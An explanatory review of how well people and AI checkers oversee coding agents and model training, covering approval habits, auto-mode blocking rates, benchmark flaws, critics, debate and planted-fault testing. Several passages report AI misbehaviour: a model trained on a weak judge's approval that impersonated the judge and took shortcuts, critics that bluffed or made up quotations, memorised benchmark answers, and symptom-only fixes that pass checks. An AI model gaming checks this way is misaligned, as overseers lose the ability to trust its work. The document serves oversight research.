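*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. These included destructive commands, internet access and reading passwords or other secrets.

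| Developers | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Reviewed less of it carefully | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Reported no such knowledge | 20 of 46 (43%) |

The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. Surprisingly, developers who knew of incidents approved actions unread more often. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more actions. One possible explanation is that developers who follow security news are more willing to admit their own lapses.

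All these figures are self-reported, and people may misremember their habits or present them too favourably. The threshold is also low, since approving one type of action unread is enough to meet it. A developer who reads every deletion command but not internet searches would count, and that may be a sensible way to work. The survey didn't cover which commands developers had approved in advance, and it can't show how many of the unread actions did harm.

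Half the developers also agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, which is harder to excuse. Under the earlier decision rule, investigating now takes so much effort that they accept the risk. They may not discover problems later either, since only a fifth of those surveyed log or audit what their agents do.

Usage records avoid the problem of faulty memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages.)

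Letting routine commands run may be a better use of developers' attention than reading each one. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read. A perfectly attentive developer would spend nearly three hours reading for every dangerous command found. That could be worth it to save a company's only database, but not to save a scratch file. A developer who lets routine commands run can spend that time watching whether the agent has misunderstood the task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers gave misunderstanding or heading in the wrong direction as a reason for stepping in, while only 34% mentioned risky commands.

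Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. But a person who approves each step can redirect the agent when asked for approval, and so has less need to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore rise when users stop approving each step, even if they pay less attention. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These are good reasons, but neither shows that the user would catch a destructive command, which may finish before anyone can react.

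### Handing the prompts to another checker

More recent data suggest that people are poor at catching dangerous commands through prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. As with overrides in hospitals, the high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are probably harmless. The plan rejections suggest that users don't approve everything by reflex, although they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

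An experiment gives better evidence, because the researchers knew which command should be refused. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an automated check blocks risky actions and allows the rest, and the check blocked 937 of them (89%).

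The testers stopped only six commands that the automated check would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands and still let 110 through.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers with valuable files might be more careful. The decline during a session could come from fatigue or a learned habit. Anthropic also benefits commercially when people leave its agent running. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users generally chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

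In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Many users will therefore no longer see a prompt for each command. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode's check. A user who takes an uninterrupted session as proof that nothing dangerous happened is relying on that check, and will seldom learn about the dangerous commands it missed. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

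### Passing tests and acceptable work

Tests can miss a great deal even when the agent hasn't written them. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. AI developers used it for years to compare coding agents. The agent sees a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Its change must make one set of failing tests pass without breaking another set that already passed.

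METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these verdicts with those of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers to review 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written them.

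The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when graded by the tests.

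Some of the rejected changes had silent defects that left the problem unsolved or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were untidy or ignored the project's standards. Tests of a program's behaviour can't be expected to detect these problems, but they matter to whoever changes the code next. Wang and colleagues observe that agents' successful changes also tend to be longer than the human ones, so the maintainer has more to read.

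The size of the gap is out of date, because the newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025 and agents have improved a great deal since. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors can usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. However, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which made the agents' work easier to accept. An earlier METR comparison used only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the work.

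Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. In 59.4% of the problems, they found flaws in the tests or description serious enough to make the problem extremely difficult or impossible to solve as stated.

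| Flaw | Share of audited problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | The tests need a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions |
| The tests demand something the description didn't ask for | 18.8% | The description covers one fault, but the tests cover three |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | |

The audited problems were unusually likely to be flawed, because a strong model had struggled with them. But even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark would be faulty. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that the figure was between 5% and 10%. METR's maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a good solution, but 27 is too few to rule out a much higher rate.

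Passing an unfair test can be misleading too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and described further flaws of the same kind in a later post. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so those tests may fail a different change that works just as well.

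The same mistakes can occur in ordinary projects. If a test requires a function name that nobody needs, the right response may be to correct the test, but an agent would probably get through review more easily by adding a pointless function to pass it.

### Controlling a system without reading its code

If passing tests are weak evidence, a person could read every line. But 69% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

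When FORTRAN began to translate programmers' formulas into machine instructions automatically in the 1950s, checking every instruction by hand became impractical. Engineers came to rely on standard tests for the translating programs and, much later, on mathematical proofs that some of these programs were correct. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) compare this change to accepting an agent's code without reading it closely. They recognise that the comparison is limited, because a translating program follows a precise text, whereas an agent has to guess what an incomplete request means and may change its own tests.

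In one case, a woman without formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a system for a healthcare practice. It handled scheduling and payroll and helped with notes, and she could not have written it herself. She couldn't realistically read all the code, so she controlled the work in other ways.

She approved or revised the agent's approach before it wrote anything. A second agent, which had not seen the first agent's conversation, reviewed each change after it passed the project's tests. She then tried the change in a private copy of the system, and nothing reached the live version without her approval. The agents had no access to the live data. For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies for independent advice.

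She also checked that the tests worked. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. After a failure, she had the fault recreated to see whether the corresponding test would catch it. This let her find out what a pass meant without reading the code. Ferris and Bonilla later compared her checks with four public sets of security guidance that nobody had consulted when building the checks, and found that they covered 69 of 84 items.

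Her methods worked well for anything she could see, such as the scheduling page, which she could open to check that it did what she wanted. They worked less well for backups, where she had to rely on what a program reported. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if 90 checks passed and 10 never ran, it would show 100%.

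The most serious incident came from a false alarm. A monitor misclassified a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly started an automatic repair, which disrupted the system. If the monitor had been able to do nothing more than send her a message, the false alarm would have taken up a few minutes of her time.

After these incidents, she had to know whether each check looked at the result she cared about, whether it had run, whether missing results would be visible, and what it was allowed to do by itself. That is less than a programmer knows about the code, but far more than whether the check passed. It also lets her predict some failures. For example, if she knows that a monitor only confirms that a copying job has started, she can expect it to pass when the copy is empty.

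The case is good evidence that a person can control what an agent releases without reading its code line by line, but much weaker evidence that the resulting system is safe. Ferris and Bonilla relied on interviews with the operator and six months of project records. They had no similar project for comparison and did not measure how many defects remained. The reviewing agents belonged to the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors. The records also contain only the failures that somebody discovered. When she inspected the private copy, the operator could easily have missed a fault like Debian's, which everyone else missed because each output looked normal.

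## What happens when the overseer's verdicts release or train a model

If the operator of the healthcare system released a faulty change, the fault would stay in her own program. But when an overseer's approval releases an AI model's answer, developers may also use that approval to train the next model, so one careless verdict can affect work the overseer never sees.

### From an answer to a training label

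A scalable oversight pipeline usually has four steps.

1. A model produces some work, such as an answer or a program.
2. A second AI system inspects it. A critic lists faults, while an AI rater gives a verdict, often with a level of confidence.
3. A person reads the work and the comments and judges it, perhaps after sending it back for repair.
4. The developer releases the work, trains a model on the judgment, or does both.

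The best-known way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer trains a reward model to predict people's ratings, then adjusts the main model so that its work gets high predicted ratings. This can therefore reward the main model for being persuasive as well as for being right.

The second and third steps can take other forms. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the person decides which is right, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Developers can also combine human and AI labels by accepting the AI rater's verdict when the rater is confident and asking people to judge the remaining cases.

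### A thousand outputs that all pass

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty, and a critic flags 90 of the faulty ones. The overseer sends each flagged output back to the model and approves the revision once the critic no longer flags it.

| | Every repair removes the cause | Half the repairs remove only the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the critic never flagged | 10 | 10 |
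| Faults hidden by a symptom repair | 0 | 45 |
| Faulty outputs that remain | 10 | 55 |
| Outputs that pass | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The pass rate is 100% in both cases, so it doesn't show that one batch has more than five times as many faults as the other. A real critic would also flag some sound outputs, but the overseer should dismiss those flags, which changes neither total.

If the developer now trains on all 1,000 outputs as examples of good work, 55 of the labels are wrong instead of 10. The extra 45 mislabeled outputs may do disproportionate harm, because each is an example of how to satisfy this critic without removing the fault. If the developer also trains the critic to treat approved work as sound, the next version of the critic may not flag those faults at all.

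Researchers have measured parts of this chain, but apparently nobody has followed hidden faults all the way through it.

| Step | What researchers have measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts become labels | People who see an AI's suggestions choose labels more like the AI's | Symptom repairs enter the training data as good work |
| Labels train the next model | A model trained on a weaker AI judge's approval can win more approval while getting fewer answers right | A human overseer's mistakes have the same effect |
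| Verdicts train the critic | A critic rewarded for convincing a weak AI judge can learn to bluff | A critic trained on symptom repairs stops flagging the faults they hide |

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label quotations from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people labeled each quotation. In the main experiment, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when they couldn't see the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they could. People who saw the suggestions were no faster but felt more confident.

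The researchers then treated the human labels as correct and graded GPT-4 against them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who used the second set would have rated the same model far higher than a developer who used the first. Themes are a matter of judgment, so the assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. Schroeder and colleagues didn't train a model on them.

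In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge in place of a person. The problems had known answers, so the researchers could check the judge's verdicts against them. After an early improvement, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

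A human judge would probably notice if the model wrote in its solution that the solution had already been approved. But the model also relied on shortcuts and unjustified claims, which a tired person could easily miss. The experiment is good evidence that training can teach a model to exploit a judge's weaknesses, but weaker evidence about which weaknesses a model would exploit in a human judge.

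When a critic was trained alongside the model to argue against its solutions, the judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and it kept most of that accuracy as training continued.

In early trials without a word limit, however, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length. When the researchers used a weaker judge, the critic often made up quotations or falsely claimed that the model had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. A critic trained on a judge's approval can become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

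*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a different method, which OpenAI used to train an early critic called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and recorded each one. They then rated several critiques of each altered program, and OpenAI trained the critic to write critiques that would rate highly. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could mark the critic down for missing them. In ordinary work, an overseer who misses a fault can't mark the critic down for missing it too.

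Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for. This fits the worry that critics inherit their raters' blind spots, but it isn't a direct test of that worry. The researchers also assumed that better labels produce a better model, because testing this by training separate models with and without the critic's help was too expensive.

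### Showing the verdict or the evidence

People's labels depend on which parts of the AI's work they see. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether sentences from the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. On a test set of 1,918 sentences, raters who could search the web were right 75.1% of the time on average, or 80.6% when a majority vote settled each sentence. An AI rater that also searched the web was right about 87.7% of the time.

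On the 280 sentences the AI was unsure about, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help raters with the sentences it was unsure about. They gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work and compared each group with one that had no help. The table shows whether each kind of help made raters significantly more or less accurate.

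| What raters saw | Sentences the AI judged correctly | Sentences the AI misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Its verdict, evidence and reasoning | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Its verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Its verdict alone | More accurate | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations, with no verdict | More accurate | No clear effect |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | No clear effect | No clear effect |

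Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with either its reasoning or its confidence. When the AI was right, its reasoning helped raters a lot, and those who saw it judged up to 86% of those sentences correctly. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so the assistance did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

Quotations without a verdict worked better. Raters who saw them judged 79.3% of the sentences correctly when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Showing raters two opposed verdicts also prevented over-reliance, but it didn't help them when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the verdicts.

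With more raters per sentence and the quotations to help them, the combined labels reached 91.3% accuracy, which left about 167 wrong. The published figures imply that about 125 of these were for sentences the AI had been confident about. No person was asked to judge those sentences, so better help for the raters can't correct those labels.

The benefit didn't last either. In a later round, the more practised raters averaged 82.7% on the full set without help. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing raters the AI's full work with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer who tested the assistant only once would have kept using it after it stopped helping.

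Combining human and AI labels worked less well across a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions that tested expert knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long documents and the ability to detect deception. More than 420 people answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. On the questions that remained after the researchers set aside one set that was too easy for the AI, the AI was 68.9% accurate and the human majority was 49.9% accurate. The best combination reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to tell a gain that small from chance.

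People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers would have added about nine percentage points to the AI's accuracy.

The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions on which it was especially uncertain. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's own answer was right, but by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. The help therefore did little for people on the questions where an overseer is most needed. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, but it doesn't show that the help was harmful, because when the AI was wrong, people with help did no worse than people without it.

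The AI's confidence was useless for deciding which deception questions to give to people, because it was about as high when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Splitting questions into smaller tasks didn't help with deception either. When a conversation was about gardening, for example, the AI created tasks about the gardening advice but none about whether one of the speakers was being deceptive, so people could have completed every task correctly and still missed the deception.

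### Critics and debates that helped

In other experiments, AI help made people better judges, sometimes much better. In an early example, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person checked "flawless" answers without a critique, they found such a problem only 6% of the time.

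The comparison favors the critic, since the 24% covers only the answers it picked out. But finding answers worth a second look is a large part of a critic's job, and these faults had already reached the training data. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it reported fewer of these than CriticGPT alone, and found more real problems than contractors working without it.

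OpenAI has since deployed a much more capable reviewer on real programs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests by people and 46% of those on pull requests by OpenAI's agent. These figures don't show how many changes fixed the underlying cause. OpenAI also saw fewer merged pull requests that later needed bug fixes, but it gives no numbers. Those would be better evidence, because a change that fixes only the symptom leaves the bug for someone to find later.

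OpenAI designed this reviewer to raise few false alarms, even if it missed more faults, because people stop using a tool that raises too many. For training, OpenAI prefers checks that catch as many faults as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. The deployed reviewer may therefore pass work that a stricter available check would flag. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

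Debate has also helped people. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to AI systems. When two systems argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single adviser argued for one side, right or wrong, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

When a wrong adviser argued against people who had been right, only 49.3% of their final answers were still right, a drop that the average conceals. The researchers had told the adviser which side to defend, so this result is closer to what an overseer might face from a deceptive critic. It doesn't measure how often an honest critic's mistakes would mislead people.

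Debate also helped in a larger experiment with a newer model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between two statements, and about half began with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again made no significant difference.

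An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor when guessing would give 50%. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by how confident each person felt, raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question among themselves after the debate did not improve accuracy.

These results seem to conflict with the Google DeepMind experiment, where showing raters two opposed cases didn't help. This may be because DeepMind's raters could search the web, so they could often find what they needed without the debate. Rahman and colleagues also let people question both sides over three rounds, whereas DeepMind's raters read one case for each side.

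*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims, although the judges in the study were AI systems. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judges checked far less once they had a critic's comments to read. A single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, so the checking, which an overseer in a hurry is most likely to skip, probably matters more than the number of rounds.

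### Errors that the model and the critic share

A second critic that catches 60% of faults may be more useful than one that catches 90%, if its mistakes are independent of the first critic's. In the worked example, the first critic missed 10 faults. A second critic that catches 90% of all faults but misses the same faults as the first would find none of those 10. One that catches 60% and makes its mistakes independently would be expected to find six of them.

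Training makes the errors that the model and the critic share more important. Suppose the original 100 faults consisted of 90 slips, all of which the critic caught, and 10 faults from a misconception that the critic shared. The developer has the cause of every slip fixed and trains a new model on the results. In its next 1,000 outputs, the new model makes only 9 slips but still produces 10 faults from the misconception. The critic now catches 9 of 19 faults, or 47%, though the critic hasn't changed. It would still score 90% on a test made from the old model's faults. A smaller share of its flags would also be correct, because faults are rarer.

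AI judges share errors with the models they judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge marks wrong answers as right when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compares nine judges' marks for 39 models with the models' true accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

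Choosing a judge from another company doesn't solve the problem. Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers share about as many errors as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that ordinary language models and models built specifically for judging tend to be wrong on the same cases.

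Adding judges therefore helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was about as informative as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. A developer who looked only for disagreement among the judges would not have flagged any of those 51 items.

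Mixing models can still be worthwhile. When Carro and colleagues had seven AI judges discuss their answers, panels of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels that used only one model didn't improve.

Much of people's value as overseers is that they can make different mistakes from the AI. In the Google DeepMind study, human raters did worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences where the AI's confidence was low. But people who see the AI's verdict and reasoning before they judge will tend to repeat its mistakes. The developer then has labels that a person has approved but that have had very little independent checking.

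### How far the older evidence applies

Of the evidence from developers, clinicians and students, the findings about incentives probably carry over best to overseeing models, even though those groups mostly dealt with flags on their own work. Someone paid to rate answers loses almost nothing by missing a fault, so under the earlier decision rule they have even less reason to investigate than a programmer who will have to maintain the code.

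Nominal compliance should carry over too, since a rater can write "checked the sources" as easily as a doctor can select "will monitor".

The evidence on how often people dismiss flags is harder to apply to overseers of AI work. Coverity's users were defending code they had written, and doctors may know things about a patient that the software doesn't. An overseer has less to defend and often knows less about the work, so accepting false flags may be a bigger problem than rejecting true ones. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code with and without an AI's review as a starting point. They kept 89% of the issues the AI raised and concentrated on the parts of the code it had pointed to. Most of those issues may have been worth keeping, but the AI's review did little to help them find serious faults and didn't save them time.

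Other reviewers seem to take more care when AI is involved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing human-written code, though the AI's code may simply have needed more correction. In a randomised trial in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviews took longer when reviewers could see AI-written patches, apparently because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. The tool's designers then hid the patches from reviewers unless they asked to see them, and the delay disappeared. Reviewers may also have checked less as a result, although the people who wrote the code could still examine the patches.

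It is uncertain whether AI assistance erodes the skills of doctors and programmers, and results from the Google DeepMind raters give little support to that fear. On average, the raters were more accurate without help in the last round than in the first, and some of them had used the AI assistant in between. But less accurate raters may have dropped out, which would have raised the average even if nobody had learned anything.

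The largest difference is that the model itself adapts to the checker. A programmer who suppresses a warning changes one program, and a student who finds a way past an autograder gains one mark. A model in training may make many thousands of attempts, and each approval makes similar work more likely. The research on students may apply more to the model than to the person supervising it. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained changed its answers until the grader accepted them, much like the student with the catering program, while the overseer was like a teacher who sees only the marks.

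## Ways to test and reward understanding as well as passing

A teacher who sees only the marks can't tell whether a student understands the work or has learned to satisfy the grader. People respond differently to a checker when a falling score brings a penalty, when colleagues can read the reasons they give, or when bad alerts are removed. An organisation can also test its overseers directly, or give them more reason to care whether the work is sound.

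| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Overseers sometimes inspect work containing a fault that the organisation already knows about | Making realistic faults and removing them afterwards |
| Held-out checks | Some tests stay hidden from whoever does the work | Writing new tests as the old ones leak |
| Judging first | The overseer commits to an opinion before seeing the checker's verdict | Time and annoyance |
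| Required explanations | The overseer says why a fault happened before clearing the flag | Time to write the explanations and audit them |
| Traced consequences | Later failures come back to the person who released the work | Record-keeping and unnecessary checking |

### Planted faults

Many airports use threat image projection to test the staff who inspect X-ray images of bags. This technique inserts a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-rays of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the item was inserted. If it was, the screener inspects the X-ray again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

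The system records the share of planted threats that each screener finds. Real bombs are so rare that an airport would otherwise have little idea which screeners could spot one. The planted threats also give screeners practice, which matters because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined four years of records from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million plants and 728 screeners. They compared screeners' plant scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests, and those who found more plants did better. A plant score one standard deviation higher corresponds to a rise in the chance of success from 79% to about 85%. This is good evidence that the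 plants measure a useful skill, though it comes from only one airport.

A fair score requires a lot of plants. Suppose an overseer truly catches 80% of planted faults. With 100 plants, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

About 95% of the time, the score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, or between roughly 72% and 88%. With only 25 plants, the range widens to 64% to 96%. An overseer who reads 50 pieces of work a day, 3% of them with plants, would take about three months to see 100 plants. Even then, a ten-point gap between two overseers could be due to chance.

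Buser and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the airport's data. About 100 planted items per screener were enough for rough comparisons between groups, as long as the average score stayed below 90%. They recommend a higher standard when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, and meeting that standard required an average of 214 planted items.

Screeners may also learn to recognise the planted threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their airport, and 34% seemed to have a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. For example, a weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. The share was 65% for threats planted among loose items in a tray and 8% for those planted in bags. A screener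 who looked for these oddities instead of weapons could score well while becoming worse at the job.

At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved or become familiar with the images, and the data can't show which. The airport had two collections of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of them every year, while a typical screener was shown 345 planted images every six months. Screeners also found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a 90% score doesn't mean someone would catch 90% of real weapons. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

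The scores left out false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect record. An organisation that plants faults should therefore also include work it knows is sound, and count how often overseers reject it.

Companies that pay people to label data can run a similar test by mixing in items whose answers they already know. These items tend to be easy, because the company has to be sure of the answers. A false date for the first moon landing may catch a rater who isn't paying attention, but it won't show whether an attentive one would notice a subtly misleading quotation. The known answers can also be wrong. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the answers came from other human raters, whom the researchers considered high quality. If a company's trusted raters all make the same mistake, anyone who corrects it will lose marks.

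Planting faults in software requires more care. The fault has to pass the available checks, or it will test only how the overseer responds to a flag. Somebody must also remove it before release. The method can't measure how overseers would handle kinds of fault that nobody yet knows how to make, which limits its use for supervising AI systems more capable than the people planting the faults.

### Held-out checks

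A held-out check is a test that the person or AI model doing the work never sees. The catering student's program passed all four of the grader's tests even though it ordered one table too many for 16 guests. A hidden test with 16 guests would have exposed the fault, and the student could not have adjusted the program to pass it.

Comparing visible and hidden pass rates can show how closely people have fitted their work to the tests they know. Suppose a team's programs pass 98% of the visible tests and 83% of the hidden ones. If the organisation chose at random which tests to hide, the two groups should be about equally difficult, so the 15-point gap probably comes from the team having seen the visible tests. If it hid the hardest ones, the difference in difficulty could explain the gap.

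Some gap between results on visible and hidden failures is normal even among careful people, because they can see what to repair when a failure is visible. But repairing a cause should often fix hidden failures with the same cause, whereas repairing a symptom usually won't. A large gap is therefore a good reason to read the repairs.

Hidden tests gradually stop being hidden, even if nobody publishes them, because every result reveals something about them. If a test has ten true-or-false questions and returns only a total score, someone who knows nothing about the subject can submit any ten answers, then change one at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After nine changes, or ten submissions in all, they know nine answers and can work out the tenth from the original score.

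Tests can also leak without anyone trying to work out the answers. Suppose an AI developer has 20 versions of a model that would each pass 80% of all the tasks they might face, and scores each version on 100 hidden tests. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% by luck. A developer who picks that version will overestimate it, and will repeat the mistake each time they use the same tests to choose a version.

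An organisation can slow the leak of hidden tests by running them rarely and returning only an overall result. Once someone has used a hidden test to diagnose a failure, the organisation can move it to the visible set and write a replacement. When testing an AI model, the organisation also has to keep the tests out of the training data and any files the model can read. OpenAI found that leading models had memorised parts of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, so even an unfamiliar project may not be a fair test if its code is public.

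Somebody other than the agent should write the hidden tests, so that they are independent of the code. This takes time, and Wang and colleagues warn that using tests as the default check for everything an agent produces creates more work than many tasks justify. When a hidden test fails, someone should investigate before blaming the overseer, because the test may be unfair.

Held-out checks work well for exposing work fitted too closely to visible tests. It is less clear that they change how overseers think. A developer who expects hidden tests may look harder for the causes of failures, or may only try more changes before submitting.

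### Judging before seeing the verdict

An overseer who sees the checker's verdict first may never form an independent opinion. A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people stop and think before accepting an automated answer, for example by hiding it until they have given their own. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses to consider another diagnosis.

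Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing designs with AI in 2021. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which replaced the wrong ingredient. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, people had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

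| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
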